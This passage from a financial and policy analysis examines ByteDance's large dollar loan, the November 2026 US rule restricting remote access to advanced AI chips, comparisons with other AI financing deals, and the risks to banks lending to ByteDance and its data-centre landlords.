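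The two uses also overlap. TikTok chooses videos with machine-learning models that can run on the same kinds of chip as a chatbot, so "video services" may include a good deal of AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nusajaya has Nvidia H100 and B300 chips, both made for AI, but lists their owner as unknown. As DayOne's largest customer, ByteDance is an obvious candidate to own at least some of them.

ByteDance may also keep its training hardware in rented buildings in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a 221 MW campus in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips that ByteDance possibly owns and uses. The landlord, VNET, has said the campus handles work related to training language models. Epoch AI expects that by the third quarter of 2027 the campus will reach 700 MW, ten times the estimated power needs of the Aolani and Nscale chips.

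## The US rule on remote use of AI chips

The AI clusters that ByteDance arranged to rent in Malaysia and Norway depend on a gap in US export law. In November 2026, two months after ByteDance signed the loan, the US government closed most of that gap. ByteDance can still borrow dollars and rent buildings, but many of the companies that supply it with advanced computing abroad now need a US licence, and they may not get one.

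### Why renting was legal

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and added to the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters need a licence to send these chips to China, or to supply them in any country to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Beijing criticised US guidance on the rule for Chinese-owned companies abroad in mid-2026, but lawyers saw the guidance mostly as a clarification, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* ByteDance's foreign subsidiaries therefore could not order Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Johor without a licence.

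Chinese companies could rent the chips, because computing time is not a physical good that has to be shipped. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A non-Chinese company could therefore buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and let ByteDance use them over a network. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the think tank CSIS, had already described such rentals as a loophole. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese companies usually rented from foreign owners in this way.

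The old rules also limited what ByteDance could buy with the bank loan. It needed a licence to own the most powerful Nvidia chips, but not to rent them. Without a licence, it could still use the loan to buy ordinary servers, networks and weaker AI chips.

Buying chips for use inside China was not much of an alternative. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider some chip exports to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register. One condition was that buyers screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reported that China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200 chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent that month, but the approval seems to have had little effect. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift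 Tests US Export Controls in China* cited a Reuters report that about ten Chinese companies had US permission but had received no H200s because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases. Blackwell chips, the newer generation that includes the B200, remained banned from China.

### What the new rule requires

The bureau released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The text uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following a presidential order, but it covers the familiar AI chips.

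The rule adds two licence requirements. The first applies to advanced chips going to a data centre in any foreign country, if the exporter knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The second applies to advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk in those five countries that chips will be diverted to buyers who are not allowed to have them. Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil host ByteDance's largest known projects outside China.

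The first requirement doesn't depend on where the customer is registered. ByteDance's parent is a Cayman Islands company, but the group has its headquarters in Beijing, so it almost certainly meets the rule's definition, and TikTok's foreign subsidiaries meet it through their parent. This is an inference, because the bureau has not published a list of companies. Using a shell company would not help much, because data centres and exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers.

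Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is very likely. The rule also applies when the chips are built into a server made elsewhere, because it has no minimum share of US content, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm.

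Companies with US headquarters are exempt from the five-country licence, but their suppliers must file reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, gave the interval as monthly. The bureau attaches the exemption only to the five-country licence, which is the second requirement. It therefore appears that Amazon could send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence but would need one to rent a large cluster there to ByteDance. That could matter a lot, given how many chips Chinese technology companies rent from Western cloud providers.

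ByteDance might still be able to keep renting Nvidia chips inside the United States. The licence applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a US company that installs chips in Texas does none of these. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access itself under export controls, but the bill was not yet law when the rule came out.

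### How many chips reach the threshold

A "significant volume" is more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of a chip's raw speed. In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

A chip works faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying the speed by the numbers' length partly corrects for this. If a chip has different TPP values at different lengths, the rule uses the highest. The official formula counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as Nvidia does in its published speeds. It excludes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles many of the speeds Nvidia advertises.

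A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. Dividing 12 million by 36,000 gives 333.3, and a cluster passes the threshold with its 334th chip. The other rows of this table use the same method with Nvidia's published speeds:

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
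| H100 or H200 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 (8-bit) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 54,000 | 223 |

These speeds vary slightly between server models. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are several times as fast as the B200, so one or two racks of 72 chips would be enough.

The threshold is very low for a company of ByteDance's size. At the reported price of the Aolani project in Malaysia, 334 B200s with their equipment would cost about $23 million, less than a thousandth of the loan, and would draw about 0.6 MW. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes that project, which at full size would have a TPP of about 1.3 billion, or 108 times the threshold. The 2,304 B200s that ByteDance rented in Norway have a TPP of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. Norway isn't one of the five named countries, but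 the data-centre requirement applies there too.

Splitting a cluster among several buildings would probably not get around the limit. According to lawyers at Morrison Foerster, the bureau counts together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work among themselves over a network. A company training one model at several sites would have to link them in this way. Small, independent sites might stay below the limit, but they would be of little use for training a large model.

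### When the rule applies, and to which chips

The rule took effect on 19 November. Its text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster confirms that it was published that day. Two press reports got this wrong. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News said the rule took effect immediately on 16 November, and Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that it would begin 90 days after publication. The bureau's press release announcing the rule is dated 15 November, but its *News and Updates* page lists the release under 16 November, the date given in the newspapers.

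Under a separate provision, data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Shipments already on their way when the rule began may qualify for a 30-day grace period.

It is less clear what happens to installed chips after February. Under the rule, a data centre without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which is weaker than an order to switch the machines off. In practice the threat may work almost as well, because a growing cloud company needs more Nvidia chips and spare parts for the ones it has. The bureau can also put companies on a trade blacklist, as it did with Megaspeed's unit Speedmatrix. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so an operator might fight them in court.

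Some of the confusion probably comes from the guidance issued earlier in 2026. Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* noted that the guidance did not force data centres already using such chips to stop. Data centres with large Chinese customers can no longer safely rely on that.

A data centre that switches to a restricted use also needs a licence, even if its chips arrived legally for another customer. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarised a Reuters story of 12 November, just before the announcement, in which three unnamed people described Chinese companies asking foreign data centres to reserve capacity. A reservation made that week brings little advantage, because the operator needs a licence before it starts the service. If the service was already running on 19 November, the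 operator has 90 days to get one.

### What ByteDance can still do

The exception for "commercial recommender systems" matters more to ByteDance than to almost any other Chinese company. The bureau gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and argues that their systems don't pose the same threat to national security. Choosing the next video for a TikTok user is a clear example, and Garekar also mentions TikTok's local operations as a beneficiary. Ranking products in TikTok's online shops should qualify too. The exception probably doesn't cover AI that generates advertisements or video effects, since it creates content instead of recommending it.

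But the exception is part of the data-centre requirement, and it doesn't appear to remove the licence requirement for the five named countries or the older one for chips supplied to Chinese-owned companies. If so, chips already used in Johor to recommend videos can stay in use, but a new shipment of B200s for the same purpose would need a licence. A non-Chinese owner could still import such chips into Finland and rent them to TikTok without a licence. Much of TikTok's capacity is unaffected in any case, because storing videos and sending them to viewers mostly takes ordinary servers.

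The exception could be hard to enforce. A company can use the same Nvidia chips to recommend videos in the evening, when many people are watching, and to train a language model overnight. The training would be a change of use and would need a licence if the cluster passed the threshold. A landlord that only provides the building can't easily see what its tenant's chips are being used for, so it may have to rely on what the tenant says or ask for records that ByteDance would rather keep private.

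**Training models.** The bureau wants to stop training more than any other use, and ByteDance's plan to train models abroad is the part of its spending most exposed to the rule. The Aolani cluster was meant partly for AI research. Aolani is a Singapore company and doesn't qualify for the US exemption, so any chips it has not yet imported need a licence for both their destination and their customer. Chips already serving ByteDance need a licence by February. No report shows how many of the 36,000 chips had arrived by 19 November, or whether Aolani has applied for a licence.

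The rule promises case-by-case review, so refusal isn't automatic, but its stated aim is to undermine the ability of companies based in China to train advanced models on US chips. Approval for a cluster of this size therefore looks unlikely. Politics could change that. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, emphasised the wide discretion the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. ABC News quoted President Trump suggesting that Lutnick may have held back earlier restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with China. The same concern could make Washington more generous with licences in months when relations are good, and licensing that varies like this is a poor basis for a project that takes years to pay off.

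**Serving AI products abroad.** The rule applies to running models as well as training them, and a chatbot or video generator isn't a recommender system. ByteDance can serve foreign customers from foreign-owned Nvidia chips without a licence only up to the threshold, which allows little capacity. If a B200 handles 10,000 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a large model serving many users at once, 333 of them running all day would handle about 290 billion tokens. That is about 1% of the 30 trillion a day that Goldman Sachs counted across ByteDance's services in October 2025. Most of those tokens were for users in China, but a successful foreign product would soon need more chips than the threshold allows.

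ByteDance could serve foreign users from data centres in China, though responses would be slower and some governments and customers would object to sending their data there. It could also publish its models and let other companies run them on their own chips. That probably wouldn't count as providing computing power to ByteDance, but ByteDance would earn much less from it. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if a foreign cloud company ran the models and shared the revenue with ByteDance, because the rule covers computing provided indirectly and "for" a Chinese company as well as to it.

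**Using chips from other suppliers.** Washington also claims control over many advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology, and the new rule keeps that principle in force worldwide. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using certain Huawei AI chips anywhere in the world could break its rules. The warning has had little visible effect inside China, but a data center landlord in Malaysia or Thailand that hopes to keep buying from Nvidia would have good reason to refuse Huawei servers.

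ByteDance could still use foreign chips that are too slow to fall under the controls. Many of them together could serve models, though they would use more electricity and space than faster chips. Chinese chips in Chinese data centres are the safest choice legally, but ByteDance doesn't need a dollar loan to pay for those.

The rule also affects the chips ByteDance is developing. US regulators presume that advanced chips from many designers are AI chips for data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless the factory can show otherwise. The new rule gives factories fewer ways to do so when the designer or its parent is based in a country such as China. CSIS warned that the older version of this presumption could cover chips with other functions. ByteDance's planned central processor might therefore be covered, as well as its inference chip. ByteDance might avoid the presumption if Qualcomm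 or MediaTek were the designer, but if ByteDance did most of the design work, the factory would have to decide which company counted as the designer. No report shows that any of these projects has stopped.

ByteDance still owes rent under all of these outcomes. The rule controls chips but not floor space, so a take-or-pay contract probably stays in force even if ByteDance can't install the AI servers it planned. Some of the loan could pay for halls that are partly empty or filled with weaker machines than ByteDance intended.

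### Reasons and responses

The bureau calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, since renting a chip would let a Chinese company do what the ban on buying it is meant to prevent. In the rule, the bureau lists the feared uses as building better weapons, cyber-espionage, sabotage, stealing algorithms and spreading disinformation. The rule contains no accusation against ByteDance of any of these.

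This argument is convincing for training. A model trained in Johor is just as capable as one trained in Beijing, and its developer can copy it to China in hours. The argument is weaker for serving ordinary customers outside China, where a ban mainly shifts business to ByteDance's competitors. Officials answer that the same computing power can run models for military and intelligence work, and that a company renting out the chips cannot reliably tell which kind of work they are used for.

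The loophole had been known for years, but Washington acted on it only after a scandal. Stan reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the announcement after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen such a thing. The rule took effect the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to the schedule in Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

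Singapore's government responded cautiously within hours. Its ministries said they were studying the details, speaking to affected companies and looking for ways to give trusted local companies access to chips. They added that they don't condone the use of Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. Garekar described the main local grievance, which is that Singaporean data centres must apply for licences while US competitors nearby are exempt. She also wrote that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. That may be too pessimistic, since US cloud companies can keep building there, but developers that counted on Chinese tenants have lost much of their market.

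Governments in the region have reason to be careful in public. The bureau has threatened import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in its export system for countries that tolerate evasion.

The industry can respond to the rule in written comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the bureau adds up linked sites. Alibaba, which has similar plans abroad, warned on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its data-centre expansion and said it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

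ByteDance and its lenders appear to have made no public comment by early December. The banks have less reason to worry than the companies that rent chips to ByteDance, such as Aolani, which could lose the customer it was buying chips for. The banks expect to be repaid from advertising and online shopping revenue, and the exception for recommender systems protects most of TikTok's contribution to it.

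## How the loan compares with other borrowing for AI

When the banks agreed to it, ByteDance's loan was Asia's second-largest dollar loan of the year, behind a $40 billion loan that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, signed in March. Other companies have paid for AI by selling shares or bonds, or by borrowing against a single data centre. These methods differ most in who loses money if AI earns less than expected.

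### Who bears the loss

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre that turns out to be worth $500 million because customers won't pay enough for AI. If it raised the money by selling new shares, its shareholders bear the loss and it has no debt to repay. If it borrowed $800 million of the money in its own name, its shareholders still bear the loss unless the company fails, but it must also repay the full $800 million from its other earnings.

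If a separate project company borrowed the $800 million instead, its lenders could usually claim only the data centre and its income. They would therefore get back $500 million and lose $300 million, while the owner would lose the $200 million it put in.

Five recent deals cover all of these cases:

| Deal | Amount | Form | Security | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance, September 2026 | $29.6 billion | Bank loan for three to five years | None | General corporate purposes |
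| SoftBank, March 2026 | $40 billion | Bridge loan for one year | None | OpenAI shares and general corporate purposes |
| Alibaba, August 2026 | HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) | New shares | Does not apply | AI infrastructure |
| Tencent, June 2026 | $4.7 billion | Dollar and yuan bonds | None reported | Refinancing and corporate purposes, including AI |
| Oracle-linked campus, November 2025 | About $18 billion | Project loan | Normally the site and its contracts | Building a data-centre campus in New Mexico |

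Alibaba took the least risk because it sold shares instead of borrowing. 丁 reported that it sold 710 million shares at HK$112.70 each and would put about 60% of the proceeds into computing infrastructure around the world. The rest is for very large AI data centres and upgrades to its existing cloud equipment. If the investment fails, the buyers' shares will be worth less, but Alibaba won't have to repay them. However, existing shareholders permanently give up part of the company. Selling $29.6 billion of new shares at a valuation of $400 billion to $630 billion would have given new investors about 4.5% to 7% of ByteDance.

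Tencent's bonds resemble ByteDance's loan more closely, because Tencent must repay them however much its AI products earn. Tencent sold $2.45 billion of dollar bonds and 15 billion yuan of "dim sum" bonds, which are yuan bonds sold outside mainland China. Part of the money replaces older debt, so not all of it is available for AI.

Such bond sales are fairly unusual for Chinese technology companies. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) found that these companies rely mostly on shares and bank loans. Huxiu's *荣鼎报告审视中国AI融资* (2026), a Chinese summary of that research, says this is partly because banks require less public disclosure than bond investors do and like data centres as collateral. ByteDance's loan has no collateral, but lighter disclosure would suit a company that publishes no accounts.

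The dollar loan isn't especially cheap by Chinese standards. Huxiu put the middle rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans in 2025 at 2.8%. With SOFR at 4%, ByteDance would pay 4.68%, which is closer to the 4.4% average on the long-term bonds of the big US cloud companies. Much of the gap between ByteDance's rate and Tencent's comes from the currency rather than the borrower's credit risk.

SoftBank's lenders depend much more directly on AI than ByteDance's do. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists five banks for a $40 billion bridge loan, which is a short-term loan that covers a company until it can raise money in some other way. The banks committed an average of $8 billion each, compared with about $1 billion each for ByteDance's lenders. The loan is due on 25 March 2027, and SoftBank expects to repay it from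 existing assets and other financing.

Most of SoftBank's $40 billion bridge loan is for buying $30 billion of OpenAI shares in stages. SoftBank drew $10 billion for the second stage on 1 July, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's *SoftBank secures $40B bridge loan to fund its OpenAI bet* (2026) put SoftBank's total investment after all the stages at about $64.6 billion, for roughly 13% of OpenAI, and described rating agencies as nervous. If OpenAI's value fell sharply before the bridge loan came due, SoftBank could raise less by selling assets and would find it harder to attract new lenders.

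The Next Web contrasted a loan that depends on the value of a stake with the loan to ByteDance, a business that generates cash. This fairly describes where the interest comes from, but it is less complete for the principal, because ByteDance may also need a new loan to repay this one.

The New Mexico loan is a project loan. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reported that about 20 banks lent the money and that the four leading the deal planned to sell the debt on, which would pass some of the risk to other investors. Lenders to a project like this rely mostly on a tenant's promise to pay rent, so they can profit even if the tenant loses money on AI, as long as it keeps paying.

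Goldman Sachs, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG took part in both the SoftBank and the New Mexico deals. Oracle sells a lot of computing power to OpenAI, so trouble at OpenAI could hurt these banks through both loans. ByteDance's lenders face a similar risk with its landlords.

### ByteDance beside the biggest spenders

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan $725 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to 丁. ByteDance's maximum of $70 billion is a little under a tenth of the 2026 total. Microsoft expects to spend $190 billion and Alphabet $180 billion to $190 billion.

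Meta is the most useful comparison, because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost the same as ByteDance's. Meta plans to spend $130 billion to $145 billion, or 56% to 62% of a year's revenue at the first-half pace, while ByteDance's share is at most 29%. Accounting explains part of the gap, because ByteDance rents nearly all of its data centres in China and its budget probably leaves out the rent. Even so, ByteDance is straining its finances less than Meta, whose free cash flow fell 91% to $784 million in the second quarter, as Caixin Global noted.

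In a September report summarised by Caixin Global, Moody's forecast that capital expenditure by China's leading technology companies would rise from about $65 billion in 2025 to between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027. It forecast more than $785 billion for six US companies in 2026 alone. On 1 December, Moody's put the US figure at $800 billion, rising to over $1 trillion in 2027, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026).

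Neither article lists the Chinese companies that Moody's counts, but ByteDance appears to be one of them. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan (about $31 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium. To reach $140 billion on their own, they would have to spend another $109 billion in the second half. Together they spent only about $20 billion in the second quarter, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

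If the three companies kept up that quarterly pace, they would spend about $71 billion over the year. That leaves $69 billion of Moody's $140 billion total, almost exactly ByteDance's maximum budget. ByteDance probably doesn't account for all of the remainder, since Moody's may also count state telecom companies or expect faster spending late in the year. But it is hard to see how Moody's could reach that total without including ByteDance.

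A forecast that names ByteDance supports this. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reported an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that nine companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and five from the US) would spend $957 billion in 2026. Moody's expects those five US companies plus CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, to spend $800 billion. Subtracting that from TrendForce's total leaves at least $157 billion for the four Chinese companies, which is within Moody's range. If Moody's does count ByteDance at or near $70 billion, ByteDance, which is unlisted, accounts for almost half of the low end of Moody's forecast for China.

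### The sceptics' case

The best-known figure used to criticize Chinese AI spending comes from Rhodium's survey of 13 companies. Stan reported that revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending on AI infrastructure. The exact figure is 7.7%, which is $10.7 billion of annual recurring revenue from AI models divided by $139 billion of spending.

It is less clear which companies the 8% covers. Rhodium's sample consists of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, three state telecom companies, two AI labs and four data-centre landlords. Rhodium describes all 13 as publicly listed, although Huawei isn't. ByteDance isn't in the sample, but Rhodium names ByteDance's larger budget as the biggest contributor to this year's growth in spending. The $139 billion therefore seems to include at least part of that budget.

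The revenue figure also includes ByteDance. Huxiu attributes about $4 billion of the $10.7 billion to the company, the most of any Chinese developer. It also lists Moonshot and DeepSeek, which, like ByteDance, aren't among the 13 firms. The 8% is therefore closer to an estimate for Chinese AI as a whole, and applies to ByteDance more than a survey of "listed firms" would suggest.

ByteDance alone does slightly worse than the average. Its $4 billion is under 6% of a $70 billion budget, or about 7% of $59 billion, the low end of the range Bloomberg reported in May. Some of this gap comes from comparing one year's revenue with equipment that lasts several years. Spread over five years, a $70 billion budget costs $14 billion a year. ByteDance's $4 billion covers 29% of that, which still leaves it far from breaking even.

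Recurring revenue also excludes much of AI's value to ByteDance. According to Huxiu, Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. Douyin's advertising earns an estimated 1 billion yuan or more a day. If AI raised that revenue by 1%, the gain would be at least ten times Doubao's income, but Rhodium's $10.7 billion figure would not include it.

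Rhodium found that the combined free cash flow of three listed companies, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Only ByteDance and its banks can calculate ByteDance's free cash flow, but it is probably negative too if the company spends its full budget.

Rhodium is also concerned that these companies pay for AI out of businesses that depend on Chinese households, whose spending is slowing. This applies to ByteDance too, because Douyin still brings in most of its revenue. Such income can shrink quickly. Alibaba's e-commerce profit fell 44% in the 2026 financial year, according to Huxiu, mainly because of a price war. Caixin Global names Douyin among Alibaba's competitors, so ByteDance may have benefited from part of Alibaba's decline, but it can't keep growing that way indefinitely if the whole market stops growing.

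Of Rhodium's warnings, the one about the stock market is the least relevant to ByteDance. Independent AI labs have few assets to pledge and little cash of their own, so they need investors to keep buying shares. ByteDance borrowed its $29.6 billion while China's STAR 50 index of technology companies was falling. Stan reported that the index had dropped 43% since late July.

### The Bank of England's warning

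The sceptics' other main argument, made mostly in the West, is about debt. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that financing for AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. The Bank expects the largest technology companies to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). ByteDance's bank loan is about a tenth the size of that total and is not included in it.

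The Bank also estimated that these companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The estimate therefore doesn't include ByteDance, but its loan can still be compared with the Bank's description of the financing.

ByteDance's loan is simple. One group of banks lends to one borrower on common terms, without the special-purpose companies and guarantees that worry the Bank. As far as anyone has reported, the loan also isn't circular. In circular financing, for instance, a chipmaker invests in a customer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. No chip supplier appears among the ByteDance lenders named in the press.

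The public has little information about the loan. Alphabet's investors can read its accounts and add up its lease commitments, but ByteDance's suppliers and landlords may know little about what it owes.

The lack of transparency about debt matters most when a company rents from a developer. If the rent pays off the developer's debt, most of that debt never appears on the company's balance sheet. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, calls this "shadow borrowing".

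ByteDance's commitments to lease data centres from DayOne might cost $13 billion to $19 billion over the life of the contracts. This would add roughly a third to a half to the $40.4 billion it could owe on its two known bank loans. Its Chinese leases would add more, but nobody has published what they cost. US companies have far larger commitments of this kind. 金融界 reported that Moody's counted $1 trillion of data-centre leases that hadn't yet started at five of them, compared with $770 billion of adjusted debt.

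Even without a crisis, AI borrowing could also raise ByteDance's interest costs. The Bank of England thinks this demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, and the rate on ByteDance's loan would rise with them.

Investors in US bonds had become more cautious by the summer. In February they offered nearly $5 for every dollar of bonds that the big technology companies sold, but in July they offered less than $2, according to figures from an Apollo economist cited by Huxiu. In August, banks offered ByteDance at least $1.50 for each dollar of the $20 billion it originally sought. Order books for bonds and loans aren't strictly comparable, since bond buyers tend to inflate their orders more. Still, ByteDance had the advantage of borrowing from banks rather than from increasingly cautious bond investors.

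### The lenders' reply

A bank that lent to ByteDance could accept nearly all of this and still expect to be repaid. ByteDance owes the full amount whether or not its AI projects earn anything, and the interest is small compared with its profit. Repayment depends on Douyin and TikTok staying profitable, even if Doubao never makes a profit.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that ByteDance spends $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027 on equipment that all turns out to be useless. Depreciation over five years would be $34 billion a year, enough to remove most of the company's profit on paper. But ByteDance would already have paid for the equipment. Once it stopped buying more, it could use cash from advertising and shopping to repay its debts. At its current rate of profit, about a year of that cash would cover both bank loans.

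This strong argument explains why the banks accepted a low margin, but it depends on ByteDance stopping if its AI investment goes badly. 丁 quotes its founder, Zhang Yiming, as telling the company to be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals. That may be good advice for shareholders, who keep the profits if the investment pays off. Lenders get the same 68 basis points over SOFR either way, so they would rather ByteDance gave up early on a failing investment.

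The reply also assumes that AI can't damage ByteDance's existing business. A rival's successful AI assistant or video service could draw users and advertisers away from Douyin, reducing ByteDance's profit. On this view, some of the AI spending protects the lenders, and ByteDance might be a riskier borrower in 2031 if it spent nothing on AI than if it wasted half its AI budget.

SoftBank's banks can't make the same argument as confidently, because SoftBank is using the money to buy more of a single AI company. Lenders to a data-centre project can make it only if the tenant is strong. According to 金融界, Moody's reaches a similar conclusion about the US, saying that most of the technology giants can afford more debt, while more of the risk is moving to the banks and funds that finance data centres. Banks that lend to ByteDance's data-centre landlords probably also face more risk than those that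 lend to ByteDance itself.

### Whether banks could lose twice

Some banks may be lending to both ByteDance and DayOne, which depends on ByteDance for most of its revenue and has arranged about $7.3 billion of loans for its sites in Johor. Those banks would be relying largely on ByteDance for repayment of both loans.

A bank that has lent to both ByteDance and its landlord, DayOne, loses nothing if AI merely disappoints, since ByteDance keeps paying its interest and rent. If a government forces ByteDance out of DayOne's buildings, the bank could lose money on its loan to DayOne while ByteDance still repays its own. The November US rule makes that outcome somewhat more likely. The bank loses on both loans only if ByteDance fails.

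ByteDance and DayOne are unlikely to fail in the same year, but the link between them makes this much more likely than it looks. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were unrelated, the chance of both in the same year would be 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. If DayOne always failed when ByteDance did, the chance would be one in 100. The bank's average loss would be the same either way, but it would be a hundred times as likely to take losses on both borrowers in the same year.

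In a ByteDance bankruptcy, its landlord, DayOne, would also compete with the banks to recover unpaid rent. If ByteDance owed banks $40.4 billion and had $20 billion left, the banks would get back about 50 cents on the dollar. If DayOne also claimed $13 billion of lost rent, the banks and DayOne would get about 37 cents. Courts often reduce such claims, especially if the landlord finds a new tenant, so this is close to the worst result. A bank that lent to both companies would get some of the money back through DayOne.

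Nobody has published evidence that the two groups of lenders overlap. The press has named only some of ByteDance's 28 banks, so outsiders can't compare the full lists. At most, if the 28 banks held all $7.3 billion of the Johor lending, their exposure would increase by a quarter.

The exposure inside China could be larger. Everlyn and colleagues describe ByteDance as the most important customer of China's wholesale landlords, which rent out whole halls or buildings. ByteDance occupies nearly 5,000 MW there. At $3.3 million per megawatt, the cost of one of ByteDance's own Chinese projects, that space would have cost about $16 billion to build. If the landlords borrowed 70% of this, their debt would be more than $11 billion. This is a rough guess, since many older buildings cost less and the landlords may have repaid part of their loans.

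Chinese banks are the most likely lenders to these data-center landlords, and they also supplied most of ByteDance's loan. If some banks have lent to both, the largest combined exposures are probably in China. These would be hard to find because GDS and VNET, the two Chinese landlords listed in the US, won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba between 2024 and 2026, and several of the biggest landlords have never sold shares to the public.

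A landlord's lenders would do better if another tenant wanted the space. Leia Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that many Chinese data centres have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity since 2023. Everlyn and colleagues found both high vacancy and a shortage of space suited to AI. A landlord might therefore find a new tenant fairly quickly for a modern campus built for ByteDance, but might not for an older building.

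Financing backed by AI chips has already caused losses. Huxiu describes a company in Sichuan that raised money by selling its chips to leasing companies and renting them back. When it went bankrupt, 15 licensed leasing companies took losses in the second quarter of 2026. Chinese banks own many such leasing companies, so they can also lose money on AI without lending to an AI company.

The international standard on large exposures partly addresses this problem by limiting a bank's lending to a group of connected customers to 25% of its core capital. Customers may count as connected if one gets at least half of its income from the other, as DayOne appears to from ByteDance. But banks must look for such economic links only when their lending to one customer exceeds 5% of that capital. A loan of $3 billion or $1.5 billion is well below that level for ICBC or HSBC, so their own risk managers probably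 decide whether to count loans to ByteDance and its landlords together.
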